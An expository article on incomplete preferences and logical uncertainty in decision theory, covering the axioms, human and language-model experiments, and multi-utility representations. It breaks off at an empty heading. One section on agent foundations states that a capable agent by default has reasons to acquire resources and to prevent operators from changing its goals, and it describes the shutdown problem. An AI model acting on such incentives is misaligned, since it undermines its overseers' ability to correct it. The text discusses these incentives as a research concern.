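# Incomplete preferences and logical uncertainty in models of rational agents

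## The expected-utility agent and its two unrealistic assumptions

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. The field's standard model is the expected-utility agent. It gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is and each possibility a number for how likely it is, then picks the option with the highest average desirability, weighted by likelihood. Economists and statisticians developed the model in the 1940s and 1950s, and AI researchers later used it to reason about what a highly capable machine would do.

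Two assumptions of the expected-utility model are unrealistic. The first is Completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The second is logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of its beliefs. People leave many options unranked, and neither people nor computers can work out everything that follows from what they know. A theory of more realistic agents has to drop at least one of these assumptions and still keep enough of the model to be useful for advice and prediction.

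### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The model starts from preferences. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as judging it more desirable or more worth choosing. The basic relation is "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers A to B if it finds A at least as good as B but does not find B at least as good as A. It is indifferent between them if it finds each at least as good as the other.

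A ranking only requires that better options get higher numbers, so averages of those numbers are meaningless. Suppose two prizes have the values 2 and 4, and two others have the values 0 and 5. A coin toss between the first two averages 3, and a coin toss between the other two averages 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 would keep the four prizes in the same order, but the second toss would then average 5 and come out ahead. To compare gambles, the numbers must also reflect how far apart the options are.

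Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to measure these distances with lotteries, meaning options that yield one of several prizes with stated probabilities. Take a person who would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Then offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is

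(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4.

The left-hand side is the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. Other gambles can now be valued the same way. A fair coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam is worth 1/2, so she should turn it down if she can have Bangkok for certain. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has utility 4 and all her choices stay the same.

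The calculation takes for granted that she values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in 1944, replaced that premise with four conditions on preferences, the axioms of their theory:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if it finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
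- Continuity: if it ranks three options from worst to best, some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good, for the agent, as the one in the middle.
- Independence: if it finds B at least as good as A, then mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third option leaves that ranking as it was.

They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. It is derived from the agent's preferences, so the agent need not have any numbers in its head. An observer can describe the agent as maximising expected utility as long as its preferences satisfy the axioms.

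A lottery in this sense has given probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has no given probabilities for the weather and must rely on her own beliefs. Leonard Savage covered this case in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his framework, the options are acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella yields a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a utility function (up to the choice of zero and unit) and a single probability function over the states, and the agent maximises expected utility under those probabilities.

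The theorem recovers beliefs from choices. If someone strictly prefers betting on heads to betting on tails for the same prize, she thinks heads is more likely. Savage went further and defined comparative belief by such preferences. Completeness in his theory therefore constrains beliefs as well as preferences. An agent that can rank any two such bets must, for any two events, consider one more likely or both equally likely.

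### Aumann's objection to Completeness

Whether Completeness is plausible depends on what a preference is. Economists often identify preferences with actual or potential choices. On that reading the axiom holds automatically, provided that the agent must choose something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and an agent may lack a judgement about some options. *Decision Theory* gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, which is harder than comparing two investment portfolios. Savage's theory requires even more preferences, because his acts include every possible assignment of outcomes to states. One such act yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody could perform it, but the agent must still rank it against every other act.

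According to *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015), von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves soon recognised that people cannot always compare alternatives, sometimes only because they lack information about them. Aumann gave the classic statement of this objection in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), where he developed a counterpart to their theory that does not use the axiom. He wrote that completeness, like the other axioms, is inaccurate about real life, but unlike them is also "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023).

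Aumann gave several reasons why a person's preferences may be incomplete. Some comparisons concern hypothetical situations she will never face, and others are too complex for her to judge honestly. She may also be willing to state only rough preferences. In Aumann's example, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefers the lottery when the odds are reversed, but will not name the exact odds at which she would switch. The holiday calculation needed an exact figure of this kind, 3/4, to set the utility of Bangkok. Without Completeness, there may be a range of odds over which she has no preference either way, and then her preferences do not fix a single utility for Bangkok.

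The contrast he drew with the other axioms is open to dispute. Independence has a well-known counterexample in Maurice Allais's lotteries of 1953. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 combined with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they reverse their preference when the 66 per cent chance of $2,400, common to both options, becomes a 66 per cent chance of nothing. This violates Independence, and many who notice the violation do not think they have been irrational. The objection to Completeness does not depend on the contrast, however, because it requires only the claim that a rational person may leave a question of value open. Many decision theorists accept that claim, since they think rationality constrains the judgements an agent has made but does not oblige it to make more.

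Savage's own view of Completeness is not entirely clear. *On rereading Savage* (2021) reports that he advised against systems that allow partial orderings, and that he compared his axioms to logic, in which someone who accepts certain propositions should accept what follows from them. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) counts him among those who argued against Completeness as a requirement of rationality. The two reports are compatible if he thought Completeness made for a better theory but did not think everyone who violates it is irrational.

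A weaker requirement, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, has wide support. An agent's preferences may be incomplete, but there should be some way to complete them without violating the other axioms. Defenders of full Completeness reply that an agent with incomplete preferences will make choices over a sequence of offers that leave it worse off. Whether this happens depends on how the agent chooses when it has no preference. Incompleteness may also create a different problem. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that, when the set of options is rich enough, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both Independence and another plausible principle, that an agent who prefers one lottery to another should prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second.

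### Gaps and indifference

An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have no ranking of them at all. A single choice between the options doesn't show which is true. If one option then improves slightly, an indifferent agent will prefer it, but an agent with no ranking may still lack a preference.

Suppose an agent scores options on two scales and prefers one option to another if and only if the first scores higher on both. Option A scores (10, 2) and option B scores (3, 9). A is ahead on one scale and B on the other, so the agent prefers neither. A slightly improved version of A, called A+, scores (11, 3). The agent prefers A+ to A because it scores higher on both scales, but still has no preference between A+ and B because each is ahead on one scale.

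Indifference cannot work this way. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, it would find A at least as good as B. Since it strictly prefers A+ to A, by Transitivity it would have to prefer A+ to B. For example, an agent that added up the two scores would be indifferent between A and B, at 12 points each, and would prefer A+, at 14, to both.

An agent is indifferent between two options if it has no preference between them, but any small improvement to either would make it prefer the improved option. If the lack of preference survives a small improvement to one of the options, the agent has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete, or partially ordered.

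Savage saw that the two are hard to tell apart. According to *Constructive Decision Theory*, he avoided the difficulty by working with the relation "is not preferred to", which must be complete because no two options can each be strictly better than the other. In the example, however, this relation is not transitive. The agent does not prefer A+ to B, and it does not prefer B to A, so transitivity would require that it not prefer A+ to A, which it does. The change of relation therefore moves the assumption from Completeness to Transitivity, and an agent with a preferential gap still violates the theory's first axiom.

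### Logical omniscience

The other assumption does not appear among the axioms for preferences. It comes in with the probabilities. If a proposition P implies a proposition Q, then Q is true in every case in which P is true, and perhaps in others. So

Pr(Q) = Pr(P) + Pr(Q and not P),

and since no probability is negative, Pr(Q) is at least as large as Pr(P). Now let P be the axioms of arithmetic, and suppose that the agent is certain of them. Every theorem of arithmetic follows from the axioms, so every theorem gets probability 1, however long its proof. Every statement that the axioms refute gets probability 0.

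This conflicts with what seems a sensible attitude to unfinished calculations. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) considers the 10^100th digit of π. Nobody has computed it, so it is natural to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. But the axioms of arithmetic either prove or refute the statement that the digit is 7, so a probability function that gives the axioms probability 1 must give that statement a probability of 1 or 0, not 1/10.

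Before a coin toss, heads and tails are both consistent with everything the agent knows, and the agent must look to find out which comes up. But only one value for the digit of π is consistent with what the agent knows, and it must compute that value, which requires no new observation of the world. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims like this, which logic or computation has already settled but the agent has not worked out. Savage's framework cannot represent it, because if the digit is a 7, a bet on 7 pays in every state of the world.

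The problem arises even with five-digit numbers. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers the reader £100 for giving the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The reader need only say "181 and 457", an answer that follows from simple facts almost everyone is confident about. Slight doubts about those facts don't remove the problem, because if two premises that jointly imply a conclusion each have a probability above 0.99, the conclusion must have a probability above 0.98. Chess is another example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force a draw. If two logically omniscient players cared only about winning, one would therefore resign or both would agree to a draw before the first move.

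### Why researchers studied an ideal agent

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, turned to ideal agents partly because they did not know how the machines that worried them would work. When Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out a research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, no design for a smarter-than-human system existed. They looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. Some of an agent's incentives can be predicted without knowing its design. For example, more resources help with nearly every goal, so an agent that is good at pursuing goals has by default a reason to acquire resources. By default it also has a reason to stop its operators from altering its goals.

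Soares and Fallenstein compared the method to the early theory of computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers needed the idea of it to judge whether a practical shortcut was good.

The method works only to the extent that capable agents resemble the ideal, and Soares and Fallenstein identified logical omniscience in their agenda as a point where they do not. Their example is a box containing an elaborate contraption that takes in a ball and drops it down one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly which contraption is in the box and still be unable to tell where the ball will come out. Standard probability theory, game theory and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another) do not allow for such a reasoner. Yet Soares and Fallenstein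 expected almost all the reasoning of a very capable machine to be of this kind, since it would include predicting what a plan would lead to or what a piece of software would do. Work on assigning probabilities to logical sentences goes back at least to the 1950s, but they judged none of the existing proposals fully satisfactory.

Researchers have since questioned completeness too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats incomplete preferences as one of the features a model needs to handle AI assistance and the shutdown problem. The shutdown problem is to find preferences that lead an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the button press.

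A model can be realistic as a description, judged by how well it fits what actual systems do, or as a standard, judged by whether agents would do well to follow it and whether a finite agent could. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the standard model can be read either way, as a description of people or as an ideal for them. The difference matters particularly for Completeness, which is false as a description of people. A program that ranks options by a single score satisfies the axiom trivially, and the designer of an artificial agent can choose whether its preferences have gaps.

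Logical omniscience is a problem because it sets a standard that no finite agent can meet. The model specifies which acts are best but not how the agent arrives at them, so the familiar complaint that nobody goes through life computing expected utilities misses the problem. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes, habits, plans and rules of thumb can be efficient ways to arrive at the best acts. But the ideal agent has no need to calculate partly because it already knows the answer. Suppose it can turn left, turn right, or first sit down and work out which is better. If working this out takes any time or effort, the ideal agent should always decline, because it can turn the better way at once. For an agent that does not yet know which way is better, the calculation may well be worth the time and effort, and a standard that a finite agent could meet would have to allow for that.

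## Testing whether an agent's preferences are complete

A designer who builds an agent around a single score knows that its preferences are complete. Nobody wrote down a ranking for people or language models, so we need experiments to find out whether their preferences have gaps. These experiments must distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, random error, and a preference the agent has not yet discovered.

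### The small-improvement test

The earlier comparison of A, A+ and B can be turned into a test:

1. Find two options, A and B, between which the agent shows no settled preference.
2. Improve A slightly to get A+, and check that the agent reliably prefers A+ to A.
3. Offer A+ against B. If the agent now reliably picks A+, it was indifferent between A and B. If it still shows no settled preference, it has a preferential gap.
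4. Repeat with an improved B against A, and with improvements of different sizes.

The test checks that the agent prefers A+ to A because an improvement may be too small to notice. If someone cannot taste one extra grain of sugar, adding it to her tea will leave her as undecided between tea and coffee as before, so her continued indecision is not evidence that her preferences are incomplete.

An improvement can also be too large. Suppose k points are added to both scores of A, which is at (10, 2) in the earlier example, where B is at (3, 9). The new option beats B on both scales only when 2 + k is more than 9, so the gap remains after any improvement of up to 7 points. A tester who tried only (18, 10) would see the agent choose it over B every time and might wrongly conclude that the agent had been indifferent between A and B. Trying several sizes avoids this mistake and measures how wide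 the gap is.

### Random error and changing rankings

Real agents don't give the same answer every time, so the test has to use choice frequencies. Suppose an agent picks A over B in 6 of 10 trials, A+ over B in 6 of 10, and A+ over A in 10 of 10. This pattern could come from a preferential gap between A and B, or from an agent that has a complete ranking but sometimes makes mistakes.

The usual models of such mistakes put every option at one point on a single scale. The chance of picking X over Y then depends only on the distance between them. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example,

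Pr(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(X) − u(Y))),

where u is an option's position on the scale. A frequency of 6 in 10 puts A about 0.41 above B. The same frequency puts A+ about 0.41 above B as well, so A and A+ are at the same point, and the model predicts that the agent will pick A+ over A in 5 of 10 trials. If that were its true rate, it would pick A+ ten times out of ten only once in 1,024 experiments. Allowing some options to be noisier than others helps little. With normally distributed errors, it raises the prediction to 6 of 10 at most.

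Fitting the scale to all three results at once is a fairer check. The table gives each model's predicted number of choices out of 10.

| Comparison | Observed | One scale, fitted to the first two rows | One scale, fitted to all three rows | Two rankings, used 60% and 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| A+ over B | 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 6 |
| A+ over A | 10 | 5 | 8.2 | 10 |

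The compromise differs from each result by nearly two trials. Under a standard likelihood-ratio test, a misfit this large has a probability of about 1 in 100, but ten trials is a small sample for such a test. If the same proportions held over 100 trials per pair, random error around one ranking would no longer be a credible explanation.

The last column is harder to rule out. Suppose the agent has a complete ranking on every trial, but not always the same one. On 60 per cent of trials it uses the first scale, which ranks A and A+ above B, and on the rest it uses the second, which ranks both below B. Both scales rank A+ above A. This agent would produce the observed frequencies, but so would an agent with a gap that breaks ties in A's favour 60 per cent of the time, so more trials of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

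An undiscovered preference can also produce these frequencies. A person may be undecided between two flats only because she has not visited them. Testers can check for this by giving her information and time, then repeating the test. If her choices settle, she was missing a fact or had not finished thinking. If they don't, the case for a lasting gap in her preferences is stronger, though some further fact might still settle her choice.

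### Why forced choices hide gaps

If an experiment requires an agent to choose A or B, the agent will choose one even if its preferences don't rank them. It might choose by habit or take whichever option comes first. If it always resolves such cases in the same way, for instance by following the first of its two scales whenever they disagree, its choices are exactly those of an agent with a complete ranking.

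More sophisticated statistical methods have the same limitation. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing AI systems with theorems that connect finite sets of choices to utility functions. One is the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that a buyer's choices at various prices satisfy a certain consistency condition if and only if some utility function would produce them. Andrews points out that if the choices satisfy this condition, no further test of the same data could find the buyer irrational. But a complete ranking can fit the choices even if the buyer doesn't have one, so an experimenter must collect another kind of data to find gaps in the buyer's preferences.

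The simplest addition to a test is to repeat the same choice. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) review experiments in which people choose between the same two options several times, and report that participants change their answers more often when the comparison is hard. This may be a sign of incomplete preferences, but participants would also change their answers if they made mistakes or if their rankings changed.

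A stricter test charges participants to defer a choice. Someone who is indifferent between the options has no reason to pay for a delay, since either will do. In a 2006 experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, people postponed choices between gambles and sure amounts to a later session even at a small cost. Halevy and colleagues object that a person might pay to keep her options open, or because she expects to learn what she wants. Deferral therefore shows that preferences are unsettled, but not that they will stay unsettled. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared people who could defer with people who had to choose. They found more inconsistent choices among those who had to choose, but also some evidence that participants were discovering their preferences during the experiment.

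An experimenter can also offer a coin toss between A and B as a third option. This helps test whether the agent's ranking changes between choices. An agent that strictly prefers A when it chooses should take A, because the coin might give it B. If it chooses the toss both when the options are A and B and when they are A+ and B, it is not indifferent between A and B either. It might still like the toss itself, for example as a hedge, and the experimenter can check this by charging for it. An agent with complete preferences that strictly prefers the toss should pay at least a very small price, so refusing a low enough price is evidence of a gap in its preferences. Willingness to pay is weak evidence, because an agent with a gap might pay too.

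### Experiments with people

In the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), Cettolin and Riedl asked students at Maastricht University to choose which of two urns to draw a ball from. Participants won €15 if the ball was the colour they had chosen. Urn A held 100 red and black balls in known proportions, and its chance of winning varied from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 across 21 choices. Urn B also held 100 balls, but only the colleague who had filled and sealed it knew the proportions. Participants could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair chance device chose for them.

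Urn A's chance of winning rises in small steps across the 21 choices. Someone who thinks Urn B has a 40 per cent chance of winning may tick the middle option when Urn A also offers 40 per cent, but she should take Urn A when it offers 45 per cent and Urn B when Urn A offers 35 per cent, so she should tick the middle option at most once. Someone who thinks only that Urn B's chance lies between 33 and 47 per cent may have no preference when Urn A offers 35, 40 or 45 per cent, and may tick the middle option all three times.

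Cettolin and Riedl analysed 35 of the 55 participants. They left out those who made plainly bad choices at the ends of the ladder, and report that including them does not change the qualitative result. Among the 35, 23 per cent never ticked the middle option, 29 per cent ticked it once and 48 per cent ticked it at least twice. Most of those who ticked it repeatedly did so in neighbouring rows, as one would expect if their preferences had a gap.

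To test whether carelessness could explain this, Cettolin and Riedl replaced Urn B with a sure payment of €7.50. Of the 40 participants they analysed, 90 per cent then ticked the middle option at most once. A separate set of lottery choices tested whether people hardly distinguish between, say, a 40 and a 45 per cent chance. Only 3 of the 17 people who had ticked the middle option repeatedly were insensitive enough for this to explain their choices. In a third experiment, the prize for Urn B rose to €20. If people have a range of beliefs about Urn B, the undecided rows should move towards higher chances of winning from Urn A, and they did. There should also have been more undecided rows, but the average number rose only from 2.1 to 2.6, which was not statistically significant.

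The 2015 experiments did not rule out a taste for hedging. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), the published version of the work, Cettolin and Riedl added a task to separate this taste from incomplete preferences. According to Halevy and colleagues, the task relied on willingness to pay for randomising. About half of the people who had shown the unusual pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Since about half of all participants had shown the pattern, roughly a quarter of all participants showed clear signs of incompleteness.

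Halevy and colleagues looked for behaviour that complete preferences rule out, even for a person who likes to hedge. Participants bet on which of two shapes was larger and could mix the two bets. For each bet, they stated the winning probability at which they would switch to a lottery with the same prize, and could give a range instead of a single figure. If the lottery's winning probability fell within that range, they received either the bet or the lottery with equal chances.

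Suppose someone gives the range 45 to 55 per cent for each bet. A 54 per cent lottery falls within that range, so she chooses a coin toss between the lottery and the left-hand bet over the lottery itself, and does the same with the right-hand bet. If her preferences are complete and she likes to hedge, an even mixture of the two coin tosses should be at least as good for her as the lottery. But the mixture gives her the lottery half the time and otherwise one of the two bets at random. Exactly one bet wins, so her chance of the prize is (1/2 × 54) + (1/2 × 50) = 52 per cent, which is worse than the lottery's 54.

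Many choices in the experiment fitted the expected-utility model. When choices did not fit it, they often violated even these weak conditions for complete preferences. Participants also tended to take longer when they gave a range, which is evidence that they were not giving ranges carelessly.

Together these experiments are good evidence that people do not always have the complete preferences the standard model requires. However, they concern gaps in belief. Every participant preferred more money to less, and looking inside the urn or measuring the shapes would have settled each question. The experiments do not show how often preferences are incomplete when people know all the facts but struggle to weigh one good against another, as in Aumann's more demanding comparisons.

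### Tests of language models

Language models are convenient subjects because they will answer thousands of questions, but most researchers have forced them to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. Larger models favoured the same outcome more consistently, and scoring outcomes on a single scale predicted their choices more accurately.

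Mazeika and colleagues treat this growing decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. It is a weak proxy, because an agent with a gap in its preferences can be perfectly decisive if it always breaks ties the same way, and an indifferent agent can have complete preferences while choosing at random. Other measures called "completeness" have less to do with the axiom. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose investment portfolios and defined a "completeness index" as the probability that the model's answer is one of the labels on the menu, so a model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. Andrews also cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, with fewer in models that did more reasoning before they answered. He gives only the combined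 result for the axioms, so we can't tell from it how often completeness failed.

Mazeika and colleagues came closest to a small-improvement test when they examined cases where a model's choice depended on the order of the options. Asked to choose between a car and $3,000, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A".

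The same answers fit a preferential gap, because an improvement as large as raising the sum from $3,000 to $10,000 can also turn a gap into a preference. A better test would offer $3,100 against the car, after checking that the model reliably takes $3,100 over $3,000. If it still answered "A" in both orders, it would not be indifferent between $3,000 and the car. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a utility scale fits better when they average the two orders, which turns such cases into 50–50 choices. But a single scale has to place both options of a 50–50 choice at the same point, so it can only represent a gap as indifference.

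Offering a "can't decide" option may not be enough to reveal gaps in an agent's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a description of someone's preferences that left two bundles of goods unranked. The models correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer, but they almost never answered "can't decide" about the unranked bundles, even when the researchers rewrote the description in ordinary language. The experiment tested reasoning about preferences given in the question, not the models' own preferences. Still, if a model rarely abstains when abstaining is the correct answer, its failure to abstain about its own preferences is little evidence that they are complete.

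### One ranking or several

Other results concern transitivity, or more broadly whether a single ranking can account for a model's choices. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues studied, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Buchanan and Foster found near-perfect transitivity in preferences among portfolios. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) fitted a ranking for each of seven models in each of four domains: lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species, and public policies. The 28 rankings predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and none scored below 0.889.

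Another set of experiments seems to contradict this. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people to sacrifice in traffic dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each model saw every pair from a set of 50 items in both orders and in four wordings. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

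Chawla and colleagues tested whether random error could explain such results by checking for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a chooser that picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, must pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Any chooser with a single ranking and independent, identically distributed errors satisfies the condition. The models violated it more often than chance would explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, and the violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

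The agent in the worked example helps to reconcile these findings. It picks A+ over A in 10 of 10 trials and A over B in 6 of 10, so strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A+ over B in all 10, but it does so in only 6. Its majority choices still contain no cycle, and the ranking A+, A, B predicts the more frequent choice in every pair. An agent with a gap can therefore pass a test for cycles and be fully predictable in the sense that Zhou and Ackerman measured, while failing the stricter test on frequencies. The studies also used different models and questions, which may explain part of the difference.

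Failing the stricter test does not by itself establish a gap, since an agent with several complete rankings would also fail it. Chawla and colleagues favour this explanation. In their model, each answer comes from one of several rankings, drawn at random with fixed weights. This model often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings varied from 1 to nearly 5. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the traffic dilemmas but about three for jokes.

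Some of these rankings must reflect patchy knowledge rather than competing values, because OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which have one correct order, took nearly five rankings to describe. The statistical model also cannot represent gaps in a ranking. It allows for refusals and openly random picks, but treats both as the result of some chance that the language model tosses a fair coin. If a language model refuses because it cannot rank the options, its refusal is therefore counted as noise. Separating gaps from changing rankings would require offering the randomising option that Cettolin and Riedl gave their participants.

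### Stated values and behaviour

Requiring an agent to state consistent amounts is stricter than requiring it to rank options consistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues gave six models a description of a user and asked what that user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much one offer's price would have to change to make the user indifferent between two offers. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250. The second flight would then have to be $100 cheaper to match the first. If the model answers $40, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind, and averaging over repeated answers did not remove them.

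This tests whether a model's estimates of a user's preferences are consistent, not whether the preferences are complete. A model can put all the flights in a consistent order and still fail. Gaps in the preferences could cause this, because someone with a gap between two flights has a range of prices over which she prefers neither, and two questions might elicit different prices from that range. A model that is bad at producing prices could also fail, and the experiment does not distinguish the two causes. Buchanan and Foster found a similar instability. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model favoured one of them, even though its ranking of the two was fairly stable.

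A ranking inferred from such choices may also have little influence on what a model does. After fitting their rankings, Zhou and Ackerman set the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. The model ranked this outcome high in half the cases and low in the other half. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When Zhou and Ackerman instead urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could tell.

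Choices may still carry over in some settings, despite this result. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time when they answered open-ended questions. However, those questions still asked the model to choose, while Zhou and Ackerman measured whether it would work harder for an outcome it had chosen.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models perform the tasks they picked, which tied choice more closely to behaviour. More capable models also had stronger and more coherent preferences in this study, which supports the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported. The choices were again forced, so they do not measure completeness, but the set-up would suit a small-improvement test. The models tended to choose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical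 order. A researcher could find a creative task that a model picks about as often as a tedious one, shorten the tedious one a little, and check that the model prefers the shorter version. The researcher could then test whether the model still picks the creative task about as often as the shortened one.

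## Representing incomplete preferences and choosing with them

Under a single utility function, either one of any two options is better or they are equally good, so it cannot describe an agent whose preferences have gaps. A set of utility functions describes such preferences well, but a model of the agent also needs a rule for choosing between options that the agent does not rank. The choice rule is more contentious, and plausible rules can select different options even from a menu of four.

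### A set of utility functions

Aumann's 1962 theory kept a single utility function but weakened the conditions on it. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the first must have the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent between them, their expected utilities must be equal. But a lottery can have a higher expected utility than another without the agent preferring it. In the running example, where A scores (10, 2), A+ scores (11, 3) and B scores (3, 9), the sum of the two scores is a utility function of Aumann's kind. It ranks A+ above B, although the agent has no preference between them.

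Maximising such a function never selects an option when the agent prefers another available one, because the preferred option would have a higher utility. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, counts this as the main merit of Aumann's approach. However, a single function does not show which pairs of options the agent leaves unranked, and maximising it does not find all the options the agent might choose.

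A set of utility functions solves both problems. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, give a short statement of the theorem, which they credit to Shapley and Baucells (1998) and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004). It applies to lotteries over a finite set of prizes and has four axioms:

- Reflexivity: the agent finds every lottery at least as good as itself.
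- Transitivity, as in the standard theory.
- Independence, as in the standard theory.
- Continuity, in a slightly stronger form: if the agent finds each lottery in one sequence at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the lotteries that the two sequences approach.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that the agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

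Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every function u in U.

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of prize x, and the sums run over all the prizes. The formula is a unanimity rule, so if even one function ranks q above p, the agent does not find p at least as good as q. Reflexivity replaces the stronger axiom of Completeness, and an agent's preferences are complete if and only if a single function can represent them.

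The proof is geometric. Moving from q to p changes the probability of each prize x by p(x) − q(x). Independence implies that whether such a change is acceptable depends only on its direction, not on its size or starting point. With Transitivity, it also implies that combining two acceptable changes gives another acceptable change. The acceptable directions therefore form a convex cone, and Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the region on the correct side of every plane in some collection of planes through its tip, and each plane corresponds to a utility function. Under Completeness, every direction or its opposite would be acceptable, so the cone would fill at least half the space and one plane would be enough to describe it.

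More than one set can represent the same preferences. Rescaling a function or shifting its zero changes nothing, and neither does adding weighted averages of functions already in the set. If both functions in the example rank one option higher, so does every average of the form

w × (first score) + (1 − w) × (second score),

with w between 0 and 1. The two functions alone therefore describe the same preferences as the two functions together with all their averages.

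Using only some of the averages narrows the gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose w must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. At 0.45, A is worth 5.6 and B is worth 6.3. At 0.55, A is worth 6.4 and B is worth 5.7, so the agent still does not rank them. But A+ is worth one point more than A at every weight, so it is worth more than B throughout the range. With the original two functions, A could gain up to 7 points on each scale and the agent would still not rank it against B. With the narrower range, A can gain only up to 0.7.

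The model needs a convention for ties. An option that scores (10, 3) ties with A on the first scale and beats it on the second. Under the unanimity formula, the agent strictly prefers this option to A, because it scores higher on one function and no lower on the other. In the running example, a preference requires both scores to be higher, so the agent has no preference between the two. Evren proved a separate theorem for preferences of this second kind. The convention matters when searching for choices by maximising one function at a time. Under the unanimity formula, maximising the first score could lead to A even though the agent prefers the other option. This cannot happen under Evren's conditions, because every function in the set gives the preferred option a strictly higher value.

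### Gaps in beliefs

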